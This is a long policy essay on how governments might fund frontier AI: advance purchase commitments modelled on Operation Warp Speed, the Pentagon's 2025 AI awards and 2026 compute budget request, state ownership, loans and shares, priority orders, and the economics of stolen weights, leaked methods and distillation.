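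Moderna had never brought a product to market when it received up to $955 million for development and an order of about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Officials also paid for production lines, glass vials and the manufacture of doses while the trials were still running, knowing they might have to throw the doses away. Companies normally wait to build a factory until they know the product works, so preparing for production during the trials saved months.

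Paying in advance moves risk back to the state and lets a small company afford to take part, without necessarily raising the average cost. In the earlier example, if there are no private sales and the state pays $400 million of the $500 million up front, the firm needs only another $400 million if it succeeds. With a one-in-four chance of success, the state spends $500 million on average, the same as if it had promised $2 billion and paid nothing up front.

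The government also reduced the risk of having no vaccine by supporting six candidates that used three technologies. If each had an independent one-in-four chance of working, there was an 82% chance that at least one would. Regulators authorised Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines in December 2020 and Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021. The other three arrived too late to matter much in the United States, or never reached American patients.

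Some of the government's spending on factories turned out badly. It had reserved capacity at a plant in Baltimore, where workers contaminated Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with an ingredient of another vaccine and spoiled about 15 million doses. Warp Speed was still an excellent bargain, because the pandemic was costing the country trillions of dollars. The same spending would have looked like a much less certain bargain before anyone knew whether a pandemic was coming.

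### What a promise could add to AI

Frontier AI already has a private market, which chips lacked in 1962, when the government bought all the integrated circuits made. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that, according to the company's share prospectus, contracts with government agencies provide less than 1% of its annual revenue. Developers are training ever larger models without waiting for government orders, so they evidently expect M to be greater than K/s. The formula therefore gives a promise of zero for general capability.

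The government also does not need to promise billions of dollars to bring the latest models into existence, because companies already offer them for a dollar or less. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), the federal purchasing agency, announced that Anthropic had agreed to supply its Claude models to all three branches of government for $1. The following month, xAI offered its Grok models for 42 cents per agency, according to GSA. These were introductory offers, and the companies hoped for larger sales later.

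Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, made a more ambitious proposal in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). He wanted the government to set a target of building an AI system that could do ten years of AI research in one, and to coordinate computing power and fund a few risky projects to reach it. He was certain this would take only a year. Companies are already pursuing automated research for their own reasons, so that target is a poor use of public money. There is a much better case for publicly funding another part of his proposal, protection from foreign intelligence services.

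Protection against hostile intelligence services is one of several things that mainly the state wants. Suppose that hardening a laboratory against such a service costs $1 billion and has an even chance of passing a demanding test. If no private customer will pay extra for that protection, the government has to promise $2 billion for a pass so that the laboratory breaks even on average. The test is the weak point of such a contract. Regulators could test a vaccine by comparing vaccinated volunteers with unvaccinated ones, but a better-equipped intruder may still break into a laboratory that has kept out the government's testers for six months.

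Purchase commitments are better suited to AI that translates rare languages. An intelligence agency may need to follow conversations in a language with few speakers and hardly any written text, but AI companies have little commercial reason to work on such a language. The agency could test models on private recordings that its own linguists had translated, and promise to pay any company whose model reached a stated accuracy. The sums would be small, several companies could try, and the agency would not need to know in advance which method would work.

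Deployment on classified networks also has few other customers, but it is less technically uncertain because engineers know how to install a model on an isolated network. Security approval may be slow and expensive. Because s is close to one, the government can simply hire a company to do the work.

### Long contracts and the cost of capital

A government promise to buy general AI could still help a company build more than it otherwise would. Developers sign long, expensive agreements for data centres before they know how much their models will earn, and their investors charge for that risk. A large government contract could provide steady income and make lenders more willing to lend. The multiyear contracts that the U.S.-China Commission recommended for a national project could work this way.

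In the earlier example with a five-year wait, cutting the cost of capital from 10% to 7% reduces the payment needed on success from $3.22 billion to about $2.81 billion. For a data centre that costs $10 billion to build, borrowing at 7% instead of 10% saves $300 million in interest in the first year.

But lenders will count only money that the government has to pay. Palantir, a software company, and Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, have ten-year Army agreements with ceilings of $10 billion and $20 billion. Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026) quotes Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, on his company's deal: "There's no money attached to it, this is just a contract vehicle." The agreements let the Army order faster, and in August 2026 it ordered $192 million of targeting equipment from the two companies. A bank would still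 be unwise to lend against the amounts not yet ordered. Even a signed order usually allows the government to cancel for its own convenience and pay only for work already done.

The largest AI companies can also raise money without this help. Anthropic sold shares worth $81.3 billion in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about a hundred times the combined ceiling of the Pentagon's four awards. A guaranteed contract would matter more to a small developer, or to any developer if investors lost confidence. It would also matter for a building with only one possible tenant, such as a data centre for secret work.

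### The Pentagon's awards of 2025

OpenAI received its award in June 2025, though press reports usually date the awards to July. The Pentagon's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* lists its value as $200 million, with $1,999,998 obligated on signing. *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* lists three more awards on the same terms, for Anthropic, Google and a company called AIQ Phase. The AIQ Phase award is evidently xAI's, since the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) named xAI as the fourth company that day.

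All four are fixed-amount other transaction agreements for prototypes. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls for better data so that the Pentagon can judge how well this form of contract works. If the Pentagon chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can usually award that company a production contract without a new competition. That prospect may be worth more to the company than the prototype money.

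Pfizer's vaccine order used the same legal form but committed the government more firmly. The government had to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion once the company delivered an authorised vaccine. It owed the AI companies 1% of the advertised value and could decide later whether to spend the rest, so the Pentagon had in effect bought an option. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) noted at the time that the full $800 million depended on choices that nobody had guaranteed.

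Later records suggest that the Pentagon was in no hurry. HigherGov republishes federal contract data, and its *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* shows that OpenAI's agreement was last modified on 31 March 2026. By then the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027, and the maximum value had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999. HigherGov's records for the other three agreements give a maximum of $1,999,998 each, although the one for Anthropic, *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*, dates from August 2025.

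In June 2025 Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* contrasted OpenAI's award with large Pentagon technology contracts that guarantee only a small part of their headline value. On these figures, OpenAI's award had the same limited guarantee. The records may omit classified work and money that moved through other agreements, so they show the minimum the Pentagon committed. OpenAI also had a one-year agreement with U.S. Cyber Command for "AI platform training". It was worth only $3.5 million, but HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* lists the whole sum as obligated, which is more than the recorded obligations under the $200 million award.

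### What the companies owed

The contracts stayed secret until The Intercept, a news organisation, sued for them and obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an exchange of knowledge as well as a sale of software. The companies would build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and combat, give the Pentagon access to their best models, and brief officials on how well the models worked and where the technology was heading. Google would also report on how adversaries used AI. In return, the Pentagon could share test data, plans, and briefings about its missions and the threats it faced.

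The companies also agreed to take part in simulated crises and to forecast the risks of models they had not yet built. The stated purpose was to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". This is the clearest case of pre-funding in the agreements, and it was probably good value, because advance knowledge of a new model may be worth far more than $2 million to an agency deciding how to spend billions. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that such forecasts contain little evidence and tend to emphasise risks that suit the companies. She would prefer independent assessments. The Pentagon could reduce the problem by asking a testing body such as AISI to check the forecasts.

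The Pentagon also wanted "mission models", versions of OpenAI's systems for national security work. A document from early 2026 specifies that the models should rarely refuse a request. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer at first confirmed that the document was final, but OpenAI and the Pentagon said it was a draft and that the final contract did not contain the wording. Whichever account is right, the Pentagon was asking for something with no ordinary commercial market.

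The papers list what the companies had to deliver but don't show how much of it they delivered. The government blacked out the items it added in later versions. The Intercept reports that the prototypes became the basis for AI tools now running on the Pentagon's classified networks, which would be a substantial result if the link is that direct.

### What followed in 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on the classified network. The amended contract provided for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combat commands. Google and xAI soon reached their own classified agreements.

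Anthropic refused to sign without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A California court struck down one version of the designation in August, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another, made under a different law (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

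Fortune (2026) reported in February that the government had cancelled Anthropic's prototype agreement. But in October, Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026), retelling a Wired investigation, reported that public records still listed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as in force, perhaps because nobody had formally closed them. Cancelling about $2 million of work would have hurt Anthropic very little. The company puts its losses from the exclusion in the billions, since the designation also affects what other defence contractors may use. No court has confirmed that figure, but a supplier that reads about the case may reasonably charge more for its next commitment to cover the cost of a dispute with the buyer.

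In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models for ordinary office work to more than 3 million military and civilian staff and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the site started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. The dispute ended plans to add Claude. The site handles sensitive but unclassified information, and its version of ChatGPT is meant for tasks such as planning, policy and travel forms. These tools may save a great deal of time, but buying them is ordinary procurement.

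Civilian agencies kept buying from Anthropic. In October 2026 the company agreed to give federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount on Claude, charging them by use with no minimum spend, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. GSA announced that OpenAI offered federal agencies a similar arrangement, with stable prices for more than two years. Both deals limit what the company can charge without requiring the government to buy anything.

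## Government computing power, loans and shares

Agencies that buy Claude or ChatGPT at a discount still depend on computers they don't own. The government could instead own the computers, lend money to the companies that build them, take shares in those companies, or order suppliers to serve it first. During the Second World War, it owned factories on a huge scale through the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC).

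### The Defense Plant Corporation

In the summer of 1940 the United States was still at peace, but Germany had just defeated France, and President Roosevelt wanted industry to be able to build 50,000 aircraft a year. Manufacturers hesitated to build the factories. Many had been left with useless factories after the First World War, and they feared that this war would also end before new ones had paid for themselves.

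That August the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a Depression-era federal lender, set up the DPC to take over this risk. Once a manufacturer and the military agreed on the factory they needed, the DPC paid for and owned it, and the manufacturer ran it. If all the output went to the Army or Navy, the rent was often $1 a year, since the company would have added a higher rent to its prices. Many leases gave the company an option to buy the plant later. The parent corporation could borrow from the Treasury, so the DPC did not have to wait for Congress to vote money for each factory.

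By 1945 the DPC had spent roughly $7 billion on more than 2,000 projects, over three times the cost of the atomic bomb. It owned nearly all of the country's capacity to make synthetic rubber, about nine-tenths of its magnesium capacity and more than half of its aluminium capacity.

Most of this money came after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The earlier part was pre-funding from the American point of view, because nobody had yet attacked the country. By the time of the attack, some factories were producing and many more were under construction. The synthetic rubber programme began with orders for four small plants in 1941. After Japan captured the rubber plantations of South-East Asia early in 1942, the government paid for dozens more, and American output of synthetic rubber rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944.

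After the war the government sold most of the plants, often for far less than they had cost. U.S. Steel paid $47.5 million for a steelworks in Utah that had cost about $200 million. Officials also used the sales to create competition for Alcoa, the only American producer of new aluminium before the war, by transferring government plants to two rivals, Reynolds and Kaiser. The government kept most of the rubber plants until 1955.

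The DPC was a good use of public money even at those resale prices, because the chance that companies would have built these factories anyway (q in the decision rule) was low. Companies now build AI data centres without asking the state to take the risk. Chips also become outdated much faster than those factories did. The Utah steelworks operated until 2001, but a chip bought in 2027 will be far behind the best available by the early 2030s.

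### The $46 billion request

The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request for AI computing is called both the AI Arsenal and Sovereign AI Infrastructure. Press reports, such as *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры* from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, usually divide it into $29.5 billion for supercomputers and chips, $12.3 billion for data centres and $4.2 billion for related equipment. The tables in the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) confirm the three sums, but the press labels for them are only roughly right.

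| Budget line | Request | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary, procurement | $29.5 billion | Secure data centres at several sites, with their first chips and supercomputers |
| Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), operation and maintenance | $12.3 billion | Overdue maintenance and upgrades to secure facilities |
| DISA, procurement | $4.2 billion | Equipment to support AI systems |

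The largest sum would pay for buildings as well as chips. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) describes hardened data centres that meet the standard for handling highly sensitive intelligence. DISA, which runs the Pentagon's networks, gives the purposes of its two budget lines in its own justification, which Federal Budget IQ's *DISA's expanding budget* quotes.

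Different parts of the military buy small clusters of chips as they need them, which the Pentagon considers wasteful. It wants a shared system with regional centres at home and abroad, a "strategic training core", and computers in containers that units can take into the field. An official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would support the whole federal government (*DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*). The official called it government-owned, although the Pentagon also plans to invest in some facilities that contractors would own and run.

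DISA's $4.2 billion line had no money in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. The account that contains the $29.5 billion held $474 million in 2025 and would hold $30.7 billion in 2027, about 65 times as much.

The Pentagon projects that the account would then shrink again, to between $135 million and $438 million a year from 2028 to 2031. If two-thirds of the $29.5 billion went on chips that last five years, replacing them would cost about $4 billion a year. The Pentagon might find that money elsewhere, but its published plan for this account does not include it.

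The whole $46 billion request equals about 6% of the $725 billion that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. That comparison overstates the request's relative size, because Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* describes the $46 billion as a multi-year investment. Spread evenly over four years, it would come to $11.5 billion a year, or 1.6% of the companies' planned 2026 spending.

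### What Congress has funded

All $46 billion depended on a reconciliation bill. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters in April that the department had deliberately put important priorities in the bill to gain flexibility over how and when it used the money, according to MeriTalk.

That choice turned out badly. In July House Republicans proposed a $95 billion package that gave defence and intelligence $73 billion, about a fifth of the $350 billion the Pentagon wanted. Senate Republicans who favoured higher defence spending wanted far more (Sivak and Touchberry, 2026, *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push*). Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, supported the package but also thought it too small (Yaffee, 2026, *Mike Rogers supports reconciliation package to fund the military*). If Congress had cut every item in proportion, AI infrastructure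 would have received less than $10 billion.

By November Rogers had concluded that the full $350 billion "is not going to happen", though he thought roughly $100 billion had better prospects (Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill 'Not Going To Happen'*). President Trump still urged the Senate to act immediately, but Senator Chris Coons, a senior Democratic appropriator, saw no path for the bill (Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move 'Immediately' On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*). In early December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the bill would probably not pass. He also ruled out reconciliation for the following year and spoke of finding "different vehicles" (Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*).

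The other possible source of money was the yearly defence bill. Senate appropriators drafted their version in mid-November (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026)) and moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into it. The draft includes $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for Golden Dome and an additional $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter. If all of that came from the $69 billion, about $13 billion was left for everything else, including $3 billion for drones. The draft could therefore have replaced only a fraction of the $46 billion, and it had not become law either. As of early December 2026, Congress had appropriated none of the money.

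The Senate Appropriations Committee also objected to one-time funding on practical grounds. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation act, the Pentagon had committed only half of its defence money, a slower rate than for regular appropriations. A stopgap spending bill does not extend programmes funded through reconciliation.

### What the computers could do

The simplest use of government computing power is to run existing models on secret data. The developer supplies a copy of the model weights, and technicians install it on a network with no connection to the internet. The Pentagon already does this with several companies' models, so new data centres would mainly add capacity. Even on its own machines, the government needs the developer's permission to run a model, unless it uses an open-weight model.

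A second use is adapting a model through further training, for instance on intelligence reports or submarine maintenance records. This takes a small fraction of the computing power used to train the original model. It is hard to do elsewhere because the adapted weights may retain secret information, in which case they have to stay inside a secure facility.

Training a frontier model from scratch is much more demanding. Berg and Ho's estimate for a $732 billion national project, when scaled down, implies that $46 billion would pay for about 7.5 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, nearly 20 times as many as the largest training run as of July 2025.

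The largest training runs have been growing roughly fourfold each year. At that rate, companies would match the estimated Pentagon run around the autumn of 2027, before the Pentagon could build the data centres, which it has no money for yet. The estimate also assumes that all the chips would work on one model, but the Pentagon wants to spread them over several sites and put some in containers. A training run would also need researchers and data that the request does not cover. The "strategic training core" could produce specialised models, but the request is too small, and its chips too scattered, to keep the government at the frontier.

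### Owning or renting

Whether it is cheaper to own a chip or to rent one depends mostly on how much the government would use it. Let P be the price of a chip with its share of the building and network, n the number of years it stays useful, m the yearly cost of power and staff, and w the hourly rent for a similar chip. With 8,760 hours in a year, and leaving interest aside, owning is cheaper if the share of hours in use is greater than

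(P/n + m) / (8,760 × w)

Suppose P is $45,000 and m is $4,000. The table gives the break-even use for two lifetimes and two rents. The higher rent might apply to a secure facility with few other customers.

| Useful life | Rent of $2.50 an hour | Rent of $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 59% | 37% |
| 3 years | 87% | 54% |

Pooling helps to reach these levels because one command can use the chips when another doesn't need them. This is the best argument for replacing the scattered clusters. But computers that the Pentagon holds in reserve for a war would sit idle much of the time, and chips age just as fast when they aren't being used. It would usually make more sense to own enough computers for routine secret work and rent the rest.

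In a crisis, however, other customers may want the same chips, and a cloud company may be unable or unwilling to supply more. Owning the chips protects the government against this, but it is worth the money only where a delay would be dangerous. The case for ownership is therefore much stronger for analyzing missile warnings than for drafting travel forms.

Companies will also build secure capacity if they expect the government to rent it. In November 2025 Amazon announced it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for federal customers, including in its secret and top-secret cloud regions. That is slightly more than the Pentagon requested. So q is well above zero for secure computing in general, although Amazon may build less if the government decides to own its computers.

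### Commercial data centres on military land

The Pentagon has also invited companies to build on its bases. XYZ's Polish news article *Pentagon chce centrów danych dla AI. Kongres chce kontroli* reports that the Army has two conditional agreements for large commercial data centres. The investment firm Carlyle plans to build on 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas by 2027, and the data-centre company CyrusOne on 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah by 2029. The Air Force has offered unused land at five installations.

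The Army says that taxpayers will pay nothing up front and that the investors will arrange their own electricity and water. Some members of Congress doubt this. Local media reported that the Fort Bliss data centre alone might need more electricity than about 460,000 customers use. Representative John Garamendi, a Democrat, proposed requiring the Pentagon to study energy, water, noise and security before it signs further agreements. The administration replied that it already considers these effects and that more procedures would slow the country in its competition with China.

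Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026), which summarises a Politico investigation, describes members of Congress trying to slow a programme that the Pentagon had pursued quietly. Picon's *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (2026) reports that House appropriators added to their defence bill a requirement for scrutiny of such projects.

If demand for AI falls, the investors lose their money and the Army keeps the land, possibly with an unfinished building on it. But the Army gets computing power from a commercial data centre on its base only if it reserves capacity in the lease, for example by accepting computing time as part of the rent. Otherwise it only collects rent, and the companies gain a well-guarded site for data centres they would probably have built elsewhere.

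### Loans

The Office of Strategic Capital, which the Pentagon set up in 2022, lends to companies whose products matter to defence. The Pentagon asked for $20 billion for it in 2027, again through reconciliation, to support lending under a $200 billion authority that Congress granted in 2025.

The $20 billion would cover the expected lifetime cost of the office's loans, not the loans themselves. Federal budget rules require an appropriation only for that cost, which is mainly the losses from default after counting interest and fees. If $20 billion supported the full $200 billion in loans, the expected cost would average 10% of the amount lent.

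Press reports have described talks between the office and Fluidstack, a company that builds and operates AI data centres, about a loan of roughly $5 billion. At an expected cost of 10%, the loan would use $500 million of the office's budget. Ignoring interest, the expected cost would be 10% if the loan had a one-in-five chance of default and half the money were recovered after a default.

Fluidstack already has strong private backing. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres with the company, and Google has guaranteed some of its lease payments. A public loan might therefore only make it cheaper to finance data centres that would be built anyway. It would achieve more if the Pentagon required something in return, such as a secure section of the data centres or first claim on computing time in an emergency.

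The form of public support also determines who bears the loss if demand falls. Suppose a data centre costs $7 billion and its value later either rises to $10 billion or falls to $3 billion.

| Government's position | Result if the value rises to $10 billion | Result if it falls to $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Owns all of it | Gains $3 billion | Loses $4 billion |
| Lends $5 billion; private owners invest $2 billion | Earns interest | Loses $2 billion |
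| Buys half the shares for $3.5 billion | Gains $1.5 billion | Loses $2 billion |
| Rents computing by the year | No gain | No loss |

With the loan, the private owners lose their $2 billion before the government loses anything. In exchange, they keep all the gain if the project succeeds.

The Energy Department has had both outcomes. It lent Tesla $465 million in 2010, and the company repaid early in 2013 as its share price soared. It also guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar panel maker. When Solyndra ran short of money in early 2011, the department agreed to let new private investors recover their money first. The company failed that year, and taxpayers lost most of the loan.

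Loans to AI data centres carry an additional risk because the projects would tend to fail together. Suppose the office lends $50 billion to such projects and sets aside $5 billion for losses. AI companies then cut their orders, and half the borrowers default. If the office recovers only 40% of those loans, it loses $15 billion. Under federal budget rules, the government covers the other $10 billion automatically, without a new vote in Congress. The office would be left with used chips when demand for them was low, although the Pentagon could move some into its own facilities.

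### Shares

The best-known recent government shareholding is in Intel, the chip manufacturer. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that Congress had already funded and the government had promised Intel but not yet paid. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

Taxpayers gained a share of any profit, and they have already benefited from a large rise in Intel's share price. But the agreement added little to the money Intel was already expecting, and it relaxed some conditions attached to the grants. A grant paid when a company reaches a milestone gives the company a reason to finish a factory. A passive shareholder cannot apply similar pressure, so in this respect the government may have got less for its money than the share price suggests.

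The Pentagon has requested $1 billion for its own fund for such investments, the National Security Investment Fund, which would invest in areas including energy, minerals, factories, AI hardware and quantum computing. According to the Department of War, the fund would need no further appropriations because its returns and income from government assets would finance it. This would suit technologies that take a long time to develop, but it would also mean that the Pentagon did not have to justify the fund to Congress each year.

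A much older model is In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that the CIA helped set up in 1999. It takes small stakes in young companies and usually pays them to adapt a product for the intelligence agencies. In 2003 it invested in Keyhole, a mapping company that Google bought the next year and whose software became Google Earth. A few million dollars can influence what a start-up builds, but would have little effect on the largest AI developers.

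The Pentagon's mandatory request includes no money for a stake in an AI laboratory, though the investment fund's broad purposes might allow one. The fund's entire $1 billion would have bought just over 1% of the shares Anthropic sold in November 2026. A year earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected government guarantees for his company's data centres but thought governments might reasonably build and own AI infrastructure and keep the profits.

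A small shareholding in an AI laboratory would give the state little that it needs. Shareholders do not receive the model weights or a right to use the model, and buying shares from existing investors would not give the company more money. The state would also profit from the success of a company it has to regulate, so the Treasury would have a financial interest in the outcome of a safety test that threatened to delay a profitable model. A contract for secure access or early testing would give the government what it needs without this conflict.

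### First place in the queue

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government another way to obtain computing power by moving its orders ahead of everyone else's. The Commerce Department administers two levels of priority. A "DO" order comes before ordinary commercial orders, and a "DX" order comes before both. The Pentagon reserves DX for programmes of the highest national importance, such as nuclear missiles. The U.S.-China Commission wanted the DX rating for AI supplies.

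If the Pentagon places a DX order for AI servers, the manufacturer generally has to accept it and meet the delivery date, even if other customers have to wait. The manufacturer passes the rating on to its suppliers, so the makers of chips and cooling equipment must also put the order first. The Act protects these companies from claims by customers whose orders they delay. The government still pays the normal price.

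A priority order can be fast and cheap for the Treasury, but it does not produce more chips. Customers whose deliveries come late bear the cost, which does not appear in the federal budget. American orders also have no legal force in Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. The US government can require Nvidia to give it first claim on the chips Nvidia receives, but it cannot require a Taiwanese factory to produce more.

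The Act also lets the government pay for new production through loans and purchase commitments. The Pentagon requested about $30 billion for this in 2027, for industries ranging from missile parts and minerals to batteries and microelectronics. That money was in the reconciliation request too.

If the government can claim chips quickly, it has less reason to buy them years before a threat arrives. Suppose a secure site needs $3 billion for the building and its power supply and $7 billion for computers, and the threat has a one-in-five chance of appearing. Buying everything now costs $10 billion. Building the site now and using a DX order to fill it only if the threat appears costs $4.4 billion on average, and the computers will be newer.

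This plan would fail if the threat were a war over Taiwan that cut off the supply of chips. The government would then have to use chips already in the country, most of them in commercial data centres that cannot lawfully handle secret data. Even so, it would be better off with an empty secure building and a legal claim on those chips than with a hall full of machines from 2027 whose replacement was never funded.

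## How software differs from bombs, rockets and vaccines

Frontier AI differs in several ways from the bombs, rockets and vaccines that governments have funded in advance, and most of these differences weaken the case for paying for the models themselves. The most important is that a trained model is a file, so a rival who obtains the file has the product. Chips lose value as they age, but a rival cannot copy them quickly.

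### Stolen weights

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, huge amounts of data and a skilled staff. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Someone who steals a trained model's weights needs far less to use it. RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 specialists on how to protect model weights, and concluded that a thief who had the weights would need only the model's architecture and enough computing to run it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture, which is the arrangement of the model's parts, from the weights. The computing cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word).

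Stealing the design of an atomic bomb saved much less. Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its own until August 1949, because it first had to find uranium and build reactors. The spies saved Soviet scientists some time, but their government still had to pay most of the cost.

Suppose a model costs $10 billion and is worth $20 billion to a state, of which $15 billion depends on its rival having nothing as good. If the rival has a 40% chance of soon stealing the weights, the expected value falls to $14 billion. If the rival would also use the stolen model for attacks that cost the state $10 billion, the expected value falls to $10 billion, and the purchase only breaks even.

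RAND defined five levels of security for AI model weights. A laboratory at the first level can keep out amateurs, one at the third can resist criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and one at the fifth could plausibly resist a top-priority operation by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that existing technology could not achieve the fifth level. At least one of the leading models of its time had already leaked permanently.

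The large size of a model's file gives some protection against theft. A thief who can copy 100 megabytes a second needs about five and a half hours to take a model of 2 terabytes. RAND therefore included hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines among its measures for the fourth level. If 1,000 intelligence analysts each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, they need 200 kilobytes a second in total. A thief limited to that rate would need almost four months to copy the model. A commercial service with millions of users must send out far more data, so a limit loose enough for its customers would barely slow a thief. This difference may explain part of the fierce disagreement among RAND's experts about whether such limits work. A government can therefore guard a model for its own staff more easily than a company can guard one that it sells.

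Laboratories do not publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a specialist estimated that most had roughly completed the second level and were moving into the third, while some remained well below that. This is one person's judgement, but if it is roughly right, a rival may be able to steal any better model that a government pays such a laboratory to build.

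### Leaked methods and imitation

Since 2024 RAND's researchers have extended the same analysis to methods, which are harder to guard. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, consulted 20 specialists and listed 44 ways an outsider could obtain a laboratory's techniques. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to explain in conversation, so they can leak at a party or a conference. The specialists thought even unskilled adversaries could exploit careless or disloyal staff.

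A rival with enough chips, data and engineers can use a stolen method in every model it trains afterwards, but the method is useless to anyone without those resources. The strictest protection would involve shielded rooms, government vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These measures would also slow the research the government was paying for.

A criminal case from October 2026 concerns this kind of leak, but the allegations are unproven. According to the complaint, an OpenAI engineer wrapped a recording device in toilet paper and plugged it into a television in an executive conference room. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. In a court filing of 23 November, prosecutors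 said that he had dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings on his computer, that many included discussions of possible trade secrets, and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

The engineer has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. He is charged with intercepting conversations, not espionage, and earlier in November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. His trial is due to start on 20 January. Whatever the outcome, a laboratory that fully secured its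 model weights could still lose its methods if someone bugged a meeting room.

The earlier case of the Google engineer also involved an insider. In 2024 a grand jury indicted him on four counts of stealing trade secrets, and prosecutors alleged he had been secretly working for two China-based companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*.

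A rival can also imitate a model without access to the laboratory. In distillation, the rival asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. If an answer costs two cents, a million answers cost $20,000. The copy is only partial, because the rival's model learns only from the answers collected, and the rival needs a capable model to begin with.

In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science policy chief Michael Kratsios described Chinese distillation of American models as stealing, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls*. They were reacting to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that nearly matched the leading American models. Outsiders do not know how much of its ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own work.

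The reported cost of training an AI model can understate the full cost of imitating a leading one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of a model that rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks. That sum excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

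| What a rival obtains | What it still needs | What it can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Chips to run the model | Use that model at once |
| Methods | Chips, data and engineers for training | Improve every model it trains later |
| The model's answers | A capable model of its own and chips to train it | Reproduce some of the abilities |

A government could prevent most distillation by keeping its model off the market. But it would then lose the sales that pay for frontier development, so taxpayers would have to cover the whole cost.

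### A lead of about four months

Even without theft, an advantage in AI does not last long. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. If a $10 billion model goes unmatched for four months, each month of its lead costs $2.5 billion. Keeping that lead for five years would take 15 such models, for a total of $150 billion.

The true figure could be higher, because another company with a closed model may catch up before the open-weight developers do. But a model can match the leader on benchmarks and still do worse in practical work, and if the real lag is a year, the cost falls to about $830 million a month.

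| A $10 billion purchase | Assumed period | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| A model that nobody else can match | 4 months | $2.5 billion |
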